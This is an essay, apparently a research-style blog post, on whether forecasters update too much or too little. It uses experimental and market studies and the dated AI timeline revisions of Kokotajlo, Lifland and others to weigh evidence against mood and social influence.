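Suppose someone starts at 70% on an event that won't happen. They drop to 40%, climb back to 65%, fall to 30%, and then learn the answer. Their movement is 0.365, well above their initial uncertainty of 0.21. If each change were 10% larger, as in the simulation, they would go from 70% to 37% to 64.5% to 26%. Their last forecast would be closer to the truth, but their total movement would rise to 0.40.

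The simulation doesn't measure the detour to 65%. A person's changes add up to the last forecast minus the first, so making each change 10% larger makes that difference 10% larger, unless a forecast hits 0% or 100% on the way. The simulation therefore shows that people ended up a little too close to where they started. The movement test counts every step, so it includes the detours. The forecaster in the example should have skipped the detour and gone further down. Going from 70% to 45% to 20% would have done better on both measures.

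A poor first forecast can also produce both results without any detours. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and a volunteer says 95%. Their initial uncertainty is 0.0475. If they notice the mistake and correct it, their expected movement is 0.0625 for the correction plus 0.21 for everything after it, a total of almost six times the initial uncertainty. This probably explains part of the excess among people who made large changes, since their first forecasts were worse.

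Augenblick and Rabin also worked out what particular errors of reasoning do to a forecast, compared with a rational person who sees the same evidence:

| Error | Movement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Giving new evidence too much weight | Too much | Too much |
| Giving new evidence too little weight | Too little | Too little |
| Forgetting part of the earlier evidence | Too much | Too little |
| Leaning strongly towards what one already believes | Too little, until the truth comes out | Too much |

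A person who forgets even a little of the earlier evidence at each step will change their forecast too much and still end up too far from the answer. In a simulation with 20 pieces of evidence, each pointing to the right answer 75% of the time, a person who lost 5% of their previous conviction at each step (measured in log-odds) moved 14% too much, and one who lost 15% moved 66% too much. Giving new evidence 15% too much weight produced only 16% too much movement. Forgetting probably wasn't the volunteers' main problem, because it would have left them too unsure, and their last forecasts were overconfident. Noise and overreaction fit those forecasts better.

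### Weak news and strong news

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it should count. So they treat it as moderately strong, which makes them overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

In their first experiment, 500 people saw one card from one of two decks and gave the probability that it came from each. If 55% of the green deck is spades and 55% of the purple deck is diamonds, a spade makes the green deck 55% likely. The researchers varied the mix of cards to get 16 strengths of evidence. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when a card pointed to the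 correct deck around 64% of the time. Older experiments of this kind had never used a single card or ball that pointed to the correct answer less than 60% of the time, which helps explain why psychologists had concluded that people nearly always update too little.

The fitted curve from that experiment shows what the same habit would do to Ines, who starts at 40%:

| Where the evidence should take her | Where the habit takes her |
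|---|---|
| 41% | 41.9% |
| 47% | 48.3% |
| 60% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 72.4% |

She would update by nearly 2 points when the evidence warrants 1, which makes the movement about 3.6 times too large, and by well under 40 points when it warrants 40. The curve comes from card decks, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

The pattern also held with familiar material. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot, and the researchers compared their estimates with a calculator built on past games. A basket is weak evidence of who will win in the first quarter and strong evidence in the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of the proper weight. In the card experiments, the pattern was stronger in people with noisier judgments and weakened with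 practice.

Prices also move by the wrong amount when people are betting real money. Augenblick and colleagues examined prices from about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, and prices of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. In both markets, the probabilities implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and mostly too little near the end. In the quietest stretches of the sports data, the excess movement was about what you would see if a probability rose 3 percentage points and then fell back, with nothing learned. In the options data, uncertainty barely fell until the last few weeks, but prices went back and forth the whole time. They went from moving too much to moving too little about ten trading days before the options expired.

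Prices reflect traders' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs, but adjusting for this hardly changed the options result. In the sports data, averaging over whole events can hide both too much movement and too little. Augenblick and Rabin had earlier found only about 5% too much movement on Betfair over whole events, because the excess early on largely cancelled the shortfall later.

If the theory is right, someone forecasting a milestone years away is most prone to overreact, because most daily AI news is weak evidence about the date but its direction is often obvious. A new record on a test of ability suggests an earlier date, and a delayed data centre suggests a later one. The theory doesn't cover news whose direction is unclear. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to update too little on such news, because they hedge towards no change.

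### Economists who overreact one by one

The same professional economic forecasters can seem to revise too little as a group and too much as individuals. If forecasters revise too little, an upward revision today should predict that the outcome will be higher than the new forecast. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found this pattern in the average of many forecasters' predictions. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters tend to revise too much.

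Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts, because news doesn't reach everyone at once. Suppose a report justifies raising a forecast by 7 points. Four forecasters out of ten read it this week and each add 10 points, while the other six do nothing. The average rises by only 4 points. As the others catch up, it keeps rising, which an outsider could have predicted. A panel's median date for an AI milestone could drift earlier for months in the same way, even while every member overreacts to what they read. The drift wouldn't be a reason for any one member to make bigger changes.

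Forecasters also overreact less when changes in what they are forecasting last longer, according to several studies that Augenblick and colleagues cite, including survey evidence from Bordalo and colleagues. For short-term interest rates, which change slowly and tend to stay where they have moved, forecasters underreact. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that a lasting change works like a strong signal, but they leave the idea for others to test. By analogy, AI forecasters might overreact to one impressive product launch and underreact to a lasting change in the speed of research.

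### From three months to ten years

About 92% of the tournament questions resembled timeline forecasts in that they depended on timing, as "will this happen by that date?" does, so a forecaster's probability should usually have drifted down as the deadline approached. Most of these questions ended with nothing having happened, and much of the evidence for small updates comes from them. On the remaining questions, where the event did happen or timing was irrelevant, the link between small changes and accuracy was only a third as strong and could have been chance. Those results came from only 165 people. Still, if transformative AI does arrive by the date in question, the forecasters who moved in small steps may not turn out to be the most accurate.

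Atanasov and colleagues add that their findings may not apply to fields where large shifts are common, such as clinical drug trials, where most of the information comes from a few announcements. AI falls somewhere between drug trials and ordinary geopolitics. Forecasters of transformative AI also can't start from how often it has happened before, as forecasters of coups or elections can, so their first forecasts are more likely to be badly wrong and large corrections are easier to defend than they were in the tournament.

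The length of the question matters most. Suppose a forecaster at 50% revises every 40 days, about as often as the average volunteer did, and each answer has 8 points of noise. The noise adds 128 squared points to the expected squared change. On an 81-day question with evidence arriving evenly, news adds about 1,230, so noise makes up 9% of the total. On a ten-year question, 40 days of news adds only about 27, so noise makes up 82%. Noise that barely affected a tournament score would therefore cause most of the movement in a long-range forecast, even if the forecaster were just as skilled.

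The tournament's 20% therefore likely far underestimates excess movement in AI timelines. The finding that carries over best is that people who change their forecasts too much on one set of questions tend to do so on the next. Someone who forecasts AI and has a full record of their changes on a few dozen resolved short-range questions could run Augenblick and Rabin's test on them and get a fair idea of whether their ten-year forecast also moves too much.

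## How much have forecasts of advanced AI moved?

The best public record of how one person's AI timeline changes comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 blog post that imagined the next few years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice its date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history of those years. OpenAI then hired him for its policy team. He left in mid-2024 and founded the project.

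In January 2026 Lifland went back through the pair's old posts, tweets and survey answers and listed the median date each had given for AGI. The AI Futures Project uses that term here for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). The last row adds the group's April 2026 update:

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | none on record |
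| Early 2020 | 2050 | none on record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none on record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

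Kokotajlo's median fell by 40 years between 2018 and late 2020, which is the steepest fall in the table and also the least reliable. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Lifland guessed the medians from those two numbers, so a rise of 10 percentage points became a 20-year drop in the median. The 2030 figure is a forecast of a different event, humanity passing a "point of no return", which could come before such AI exists.

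The record is firmer from August 2021 on. Kokotajlo moved his date two years earlier, then about three and a half years later, then one and a half years earlier, which returned it to its starting point of 2029. Lifland moved his date 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, then pushed it back four years, and then moved it about two years earlier.

### The reasons they gave

Some of the reasons Lifland gave for changing his forecast are specific. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, one of competition mathematics and one of general knowledge. In December 2024 an early version of the group's timelines model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and AI systems scored higher than he had guessed on a test of research engineering. In July 2025 he moved his forecast later by two years because the group had corrected errors in its model and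 there were signs that AI tools could slow programmers down.

The reasons for other changes have mostly been forgotten. Between July 2022 and mid-2024, Lifland's median moved 15 years closer, from 2050 to 2035. He says he forgets exactly why he moved it the first 12 years, but suggests faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4. He also forgets why he moved it the other three, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have had good evidence, but if he had already considered it, he was counting it twice.

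Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 in January 2025 to 2028 in February. He credited an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work. But he added that he probably found it convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", meaning the shrinking gains from training ever larger models on text. If that is right, the evidence had arrived months before he changed his forecast.

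Forecasters also influence one another. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about 210 days. But AI had not made the very large jump he had thought possible for 2025. Kokotajlo discussed this with Greenblatt that month, agreed with the direction of the argument, and put his own median at the end of 2029.

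A forecaster's view can also change while the forecast date stays the same. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If he had given such AI the same chance of arriving each year until it came, two years without it would have moved his median two years later. Keeping it at 2027 suggests that he thought progress had been fast or that he had not recalculated.

### Changes that were not changes of mind

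Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrongly reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved it from 2027 to 2034 that January. By October, Kokotajlo had moved it earlier again.

The 2027 date comes from the scenario. Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was a year later, but the scenario's timeline hadn't changed. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be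 Buying Humanity Time* nonetheless described them as backpedaling from a prediction that fully autonomous coding would probably arrive by 2027. The 2034 date probably comes from the group's model. Their website displayed the model's results for Lifland's settings by default until several newspapers had reported them as Kokotajlo's view.

A model's forecast can also change a lot while its users' own forecasts barely change. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, but neither forecaster's AGI median moved by more than about six months between November and January. Lifland had already pushed his forecast back two years in November, after seeing intermediate results. He had also never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he said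 2030 because the model might be flawed or leave something out.

Even the six-month change may only reflect how Lifland recorded the forecasts. Kokotajlo said "end of 2029" in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November, and he may have meant the same date both times. Lifland counted a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so he listed the November forecast as mid-2030.

The forecasts' assumptions also changed. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the coding forecast published with the scenario, assumed no catastrophes, no deliberate slowdown and no major supply disruptions. Later documents from the group implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the August 2026 update went back to assuming none. Anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown should then have given an earlier date, even if their view of AI had not changed.

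### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project published three updates in 2026. The first two focused on the Automated Coder and the third on the Superhuman AI Researcher. Only TED-AI appears in all three. On 2 April the group moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of METR's measurements of time horizons. New models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024, and METR had improved its method. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

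Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he changed this to one year because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Cutting the task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at his new pace on a plain exponential trend. So perhaps a third of his 17-month change came from his impression of one model rather than from a measured trend.

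The measurements were uncertain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She considered her forecast much too conservative, but she also reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that measurement. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than 14 months of progress at Kokotajlo's new pace. One such measurement can't justify moving a date by a year, but several in a row can. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author treated one round of surprisingly good models as ordinary variation, and became more confident that progress was speeding up when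 the next round beat expectations too.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and attributed the changes to better modelling and evidence. A reader asked whether OpenAI's new Astra model had influenced the forecast. One of the group answered that it hadn't, because they expected increasingly powerful models and had tried to allow for them in advance. A rational forecaster treats expected news this way, however impressive it is.

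The November update was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

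Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which made the growth less abrupt and the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered runs deserve less trust than these extrapolations because fewer than 4% of the model's runs had reached 1.7-fold, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The few that did may have matched by luck, and the group itself looked for mistakes in the model.

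Other forecasters moved in the same two weeks. On 6 November Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of a compounding speed-up implied superintelligence within a year. A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, said he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. His main stated reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. He gave no probabilities for either view, so the exact size of his shift is unknown. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

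Within three weeks, Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings and then, on 22 November, retreated from it. He argued in part that Anthropic had probably also increased the computing power it spends on experiments. In one model, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would speed up progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI. He also distrusted polls in which Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups from AI as high as 12-fold. Even a 7-fold speed-up would imply that the company would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only a little larger.

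The disagreement affects how large the update should be. A 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI was far above what the group's model predicted. A speed-up of around 1.2-fold would have been much closer to the prediction and would have justified a much smaller change.

### Why crowds should move less

When a person changes a forecast, some of the change is a response to news and the rest has private causes, such as rereading an old argument or being in a bad mood. Averaging many people's forecasts mostly cancels the private changes. Suppose news typically moves everyone's credence by 3 points in a month, and private causes move each person's by another 7. One person's credence will typically change by 7.6 points (√(3² + 7²)), but the average of 100 people will change by only 3.1 (√(3² + 7²/100)). A crowd's median behaves in much the same way. It also doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts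 are, so a forecaster who moves from 2035 to 2028 has no effect on a median of 2050.

Taking a crowd's median doesn't cancel out shifts caused by news that everyone reads, as the two weeks after METR's report showed. The median of a group of only Cotra, Patel, Kokotajlo and their colleagues would have jumped nearly as far as its members did. A crowd's median can also move when its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind.

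This makes the largest crowd movements hard to interpret. On Metaculus, the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 and less than ten years away by the end of 2024. The question uses an unusual test that includes assembling a model car, so that date isn't comparable with the AI Futures Project's. Anyone can join the site, and people who joined after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 may already have expected general AI soon.

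Surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. It had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys, so a large response is understandable, but the second survey also drew on more conferences and had mostly different respondents. The 13-year change is also smaller than the difference that question wording alone made in 2023.

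The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by surveying the same experts repeatedly. Its definition of AGI is demanding, and the median expert's answers in 2026 put the unconditional date at around 2057, decades later than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's forecast. The forecasters therefore disagree by far more than either man has changed his forecast since 2024.

Crowds might also move too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow as well. This looks like what economists find in professional forecasting, where the average forecast adjusts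 too slowly. But the comparison is close to a single observation, since one burst of fast progress would make every forecast too slow at the same time.

### Measured against the yardstick

The rational limit on movement applies to credences, not median dates, so the table below converts each forecaster's median into a rough credence that TED-AI will arrive by the end of 2027. The conversion assumes that, until TED-AI arrives, each forecaster gives it the same chance of arriving every year, set to match his stated median. For August 2026, it puts Kokotajlo's median at the start of 2029 and leaves Lifland's at mid-2033.

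| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57% | 24% |
| April 2025 | 44% | 26% |
| July–August 2025 | 31% | 20% |
| November 2025 | 27% | 14% |
| January 2026 | 24% | 14% |
| April 2026 | 31% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 33% | 13% |
| November 2026 | 35–65% (range for the whole group) | 35–65% (range for the whole group) |

Assuming a constant yearly chance seems to give slightly too high a probability for early dates. Lifland's model settings in December 2025 gave a 10% chance of full automation of coding by mid-2027 and a median of mid-2032. A constant yearly chance with the same median would give a 14% chance by mid-2027.

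Kokotajlo's shift toward later dates in 2025 looks ordinary in these terms. Between January 2025 and January 2026, his median moved about three and a half years later and his credence fell from 57% to 24%. The passing of a year without such AI would alone have cut his credence to about 42%, which leaves about 18 points attributable to news and rethinking.

His whole path also fits the yardstick. He started with an uncertainty of 0.245, and 22 of the 36 months to the end of 2027 had passed by November 2026, so evenly spread evidence would have produced about 0.15 of movement. His squared changes add up to about 0.14, even if his November credence was at the top of the group's range, 65%. However, he ended nearly as uncertain as he began. Across many questions, that much movement with so little drop in uncertainty would be a sign of excess movement, but one question can't show it.

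Lifland's dates swung by four years between April 2025 and January 2026, but his credence for the end of 2027 changed by only 12 points, because his median was far from that date and his probability curve was flat. Nearly all of his movement came in November 2026. If he rose from 13% to 35%, the bottom of the group's range, he moved 22 points in 86 days, compared with a typical change of about 14. His total movement since January 2025 would then be about half the yardstick's limit. It would reach the limit if he rose to 45%, and would be about two and a half times the limit at 65%.

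The step from 13% to 35% is justified only if the autumn's evidence was about 3.6 times as likely in a world where TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 as in one where it doesn't. METR's report could be that strong if its estimate of AI's contribution is about right. If Tadepalli is right, the report is weaker than that, and other evidence would have to make up the difference.

Lifland's move from 2050 to 2035 between July 2022 and mid-2024 is the hardest change to defend. On the same assumption, his credence that such AI would arrive by 2040 rose from 35% to 62%. That 27-point rise is about 1.7 times the typical change over two years, and he can't remember why he made it, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have been reason enough. When Kokotajlo made his early change from 2070 to 2050, his credence in arrival by 2040 rose from 30% to 40%, which is less than the typical change of about 13 points over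 that time.

None of this shows how much a forecast moves from day to day. Nobody appears to have published a series of one person's daily forecasts of an AI milestone. Kokotajlo's record has 12 dated entries between August 2021 and January 2026, about one every five months, and the shortest gap between the group's updates in 2026 was 86 days. People also tend to announce a forecast when it has changed, and they round it. With a median five years away, rounding to the nearest year can hide a change of up to about 3.5 points, as much as a week of news would typically cause. Kokotajlo's forecast could therefore have changed slightly every day for years without the record showing it.

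## Do the swings reflect evidence or mood?

Forecasters are not very good at explaining why they changed their minds. Lifland could not remember exactly why he had moved his AGI date 12 years closer. A change can come from news, a passing mood, other forecasters, or a mixture, and its size rarely reveals the cause. Whether the change lasts is a better clue, because the effect of real evidence should persist, on average, while the effect of a bad night's sleep should be gone within days.

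### The case for evidence

A single piece of evidence can justify moving a forecast by a year. Suppose Ines thinks the Automated Coder will arrive once the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete has doubled five more times. That would take 2.9 years if the length doubles every 210 days, and 1.8 years if it doubles every 135 days. A measurement that changed her estimate of the doubling time from 210 days to 135 would bring her forecast forward by about a year.

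She should move less if she already took the faster pace seriously. If she gave it a 20% chance, her mean date was 2.7 years away, and the measurement brings it 10 months closer. A measurement that confirmed the slower pace would push her date back by two and a half months. The larger move is rational because she thought it less likely. A forecaster who moves her date a year earlier after every second model release can't really have given fast progress a 20% chance.

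One release can also supply evidence for months. In the comments under *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa gave a hypothetical example in which a company publishes a model's test results, people get to try the model a couple of weeks later, developers then build tools that get more out of it, and safety researchers check whether a weaker model can supervise it. Kwa compared this with the S&P 500 share index, which often moves 1% in a week but moves 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade. Kwa still guessed that the typical week's move is well over half as large as it would be if news arrived perfectly evenly.

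Another commenter thought nearly all day-to-day news was too slight or irrelevant to justify changing a forecast, because so much of the probability depends on developments nobody has thought of yet. In their joint statement, Kwa and Chan granted that feelings fluctuate too, but wrote that people leave those fluctuations out of the numbers they report. Experiments on mood give some reason to doubt that people can keep their feelings out of their estimates.

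### Fear and estimates of danger

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short news story about one person's death and then estimate how many people die of various causes. The story raised their estimates for all kinds of causes, including unrelated ones, and a cheerful story lowered estimates just as widely. A story about a murder is not evidence about floods, so the readers seem to have treated their low spirits as information about how dangerous the world is.

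Later studies of fear point the same way, though the effect is modest. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples totaling 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, meaning either higher estimates of risk or less willingness to take one. Fear therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in caution between people. The correlation was also 0.22 in the 19 samples in which people estimated how likely something was, and results varied much less across those samples than across the ones that tested people's choices.

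Many of those samples compared people who are fearful by temperament with people who aren't, so they are better evidence about lasting differences between forecasters than about one forecaster's daily swings. In the 28 samples where experimenters frightened people on purpose, the average correlation was 0.16, which puts a frightened group about a third of a standard deviation above a calm one. If forecasters' probabilities for a milestone had a standard deviation of 20 points, and fear affected them as it did in those samples, frightening them in a laboratory would shift their average answer by about 6 points, and an ordinary bad day would presumably shift it less.

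Some experiments have found no effect of mood on people's choices or judgments about risk. Garcia Campos and Lempert (2025), in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, showed people a news video about either a car crash or train schedules, then offered them choices between a certain $5 and a gamble. In the larger of their two studies, with 229 people, the crash video clearly worsened viewers' mood. When the odds were known, those viewers gambled 48.1% of the time, against 47.7% for those who saw the train schedules. When a grey bar hid part of the odds, the figures were 41.4% and 43.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. The first study in *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain* also found that films changed people's feelings but not their judgments of avalanche risk.

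The gambling result is weaker evidence about forecasts than it seems. Someone choosing between $5 and a printed 50% chance of $10 doesn't have to estimate a probability, so there is little for mood to distort. Video may also be a poor way to frighten people, since the three samples in Wake and colleagues' collection that used it had an average correlation of only 0.06. The avalanche result is harder to dismiss because it concerned a judgment of risk.

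In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people are pessimistic about risks and angry people optimistic. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of their experiments with 780 Americans. They found the same pattern for general optimism and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or willingness to take risks. The study measured lasting temperament, so it is only indirect evidence about moods. Still, few events are as ambiguous as the arrival of transformative AI, and because some forecasters dread it while others long for it, the same gloomy mood could push two forecasts in opposite directions.

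The most direct evidence about one person's swings comes from researchers who contacted students by mobile phone at 30 random moments during working hours and asked them each time to report their mood and assess a risk. How pleasant and how stirred up the students felt helped explain their assessments, even after the researchers accounted for how severe and how likely the students thought the harm was. When the students later reassessed six of the risks, they rated them lower than they had in the moment.

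Feelings about the subject itself seem to matter more than a mood left over from something else. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions on risk*, pooled eight experiments with 5,336 people. Emotion about a threat affected how people judged that threat more than how they judged an unrelated one. Anger about the threat made it seem riskier, while anger about something else made it seem less risky. Efendic (2021) confirmed an older finding that people who see a technology as more beneficial also see it as less risky, and found signs that the strength of this link can depend on mood.

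A startling release gives forecasters new evidence and strong feelings about AI at the same time. Both may push the forecast the same way, which would make it hard to separate evidence from mood.

### Rain, smog and financial analysts

Financial analysts' forecasts are dated and on record. Ed deHaan, Joshua Madsen and Joseph Piotroski (2017) compared analysts who follow the same company from different cities, so that some have sunshine and others rain when the company announces its earnings. Their study covered 5,456 analysts and 636,000 observations. Madsen told the University of Minnesota (2018) that analysts working under rain, snow or cloud were less likely to issue a report, took longer when they did, and forecast lower earnings. According to Elfenbein (2015), in *The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts*, bad weather cut an analyst's chance of publishing an annual earnings forecast, a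 buy or sell recommendation, or a target price by 9% to 18%.

Smog is associated with similar changes. Dong, Fisman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Pollution, Affect, and Forecasting Bias*, studied Chinese analysts who visited the companies they covered. Relative to the company's eventual profits, forecasts were more than 1 percentage point lower when pollution was severe on the day of the visit than when the air was good. The effect appeared only in forecasts announced in the weeks just after the visit, which led the researchers to suspect mood. *Air pollution and analyst information production* reports that analysts in the worst pollution were 14% less likely to revise their earnings forecasts than analysts in cleaner air.

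These studies infer mood from the weather rather than measuring it, and dirty air might dull people's thinking directly. But in both the rain and smog studies, bad conditions made analysts gloomier and slower. Bad weather may slow investors too. George Mason University's *Even Smart Investors Get the Rainy Day Blues* (2021) describes research in which bad weather around large investors weakened the market's first reaction to earnings news, and prices caught up over the following months.

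AI forecasters mostly publish when they feel like it, so low mood may affect their forecasts more by delaying revisions than by making them more pessimistic. If someone puts off a revision through a miserable month and makes it on the first good day, their mood has determined when the forecast changes, even if evidence determines by how much.

### When the gut catches up with the head

Sometimes the feeling is a response to evidence that the forecaster accepted long ago. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but he still felt surprised when he first tried one of the new models of early 2023. Researchers also put 25 AI agents in a simulated town much like the computer game The Sims, and seeing a picture of it made him more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. A year earlier, he would have said that he was very likely to see something like this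 one day, so his gut reaction was to something he already expected.

He shows how this affects a forecast with an example about GPT-6, which was still years away when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If you saw that it was, you would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it wasn't, at 10%. Your credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is far off and the danger doesn't feel real yet, so you guess 20% instead of 50% for the case where it is scary smart, which lowers your overall credence to 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as smart as you expected, you jump to 50%.

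Your credence was going to rise by 24 points on average, but a rational forecaster can't expect their own credence to rise. Carlsmith adds that someone could use this to take your money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 after a catastrophe, and you expect to value it at $20 if GPT-6 turns out scary. You would agree today to sell it for $30 in that case. But if GPT-6 did turn out scary, you would value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. A timeline forecaster makes the same mistake by predicting for years that AI will soon write most software, then moving their date for transformative AI two years earlier when it does.

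Expecting to be more frightened later is not always a reason to raise your estimate now. Someone with a flying phobia knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will go up once they are on the plane, but has no reason to adopt that estimate beforehand. On AI, Carlsmith leans towards trusting his future self, who will have seen more. He also describes the opposite failure, in which people get used to things so quickly that a machine that would once have alarmed them can seem harmless when they meet it in their own home.

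### Other people's forecasts

Forecasters may revise their public forecasts slowly to protect their reputations. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a forecaster called Bob, who says in January that there is a 75% chance of a recession that summer but by February believes it is 50%. Admitting this would lose him the credit if the recession came, but he would look worse if he kept saying 75% and it didn't. So he says 70% and lowers his public number gradually over the next few months, and anyone who knows the habit can predict the decline.

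Christiano thought that this bias was mostly unconscious. One blogger replied that Bob was reporting dishonestly, and that people commonly do worse by sticking to 75% until the last defensible moment and avoiding clear statements altogether. Christiano also warned that outsiders can't easily spot the habit. Suppose that if an event is coming, there is a 1% chance each day of seeing a sign of it. An honest forecaster who sees no sign should halve their odds about every 70 days, and that slow decline would look just like Bob's.

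Reporting a change of view gradually can greatly reduce measured movement. If Bob's view drops from 75% to 50% but he moves his reported forecast only a fifth of the remaining distance each month, his squared changes will add up to about 69 squared points, compared with 625 if he reported the whole drop at once. He could add a lot of noise to his forecasts and still pass a test for excess movement.

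Forecasters who react to each other's reactions have the opposite problem. Suppose two colleagues read a report that justifies raising their forecasts by 4 points, and each then adds half of the other's latest change. Their forecasts rise by 4 points, then 2, then 1, and so on, until they are about 8 points higher, twice what the report justified. Neither has an obvious reason to lower their forecast, because each can point to a well-informed colleague who agrees.

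Some people deliberately wait for others to endorse an argument before they update on it. Carlsmith describes someone who will keep their probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 until the argument for it appears in a leading scientific journal. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their probability above 1%, that probability should already be above 1 in 1,000.

### Evidence accumulates and noise reverses

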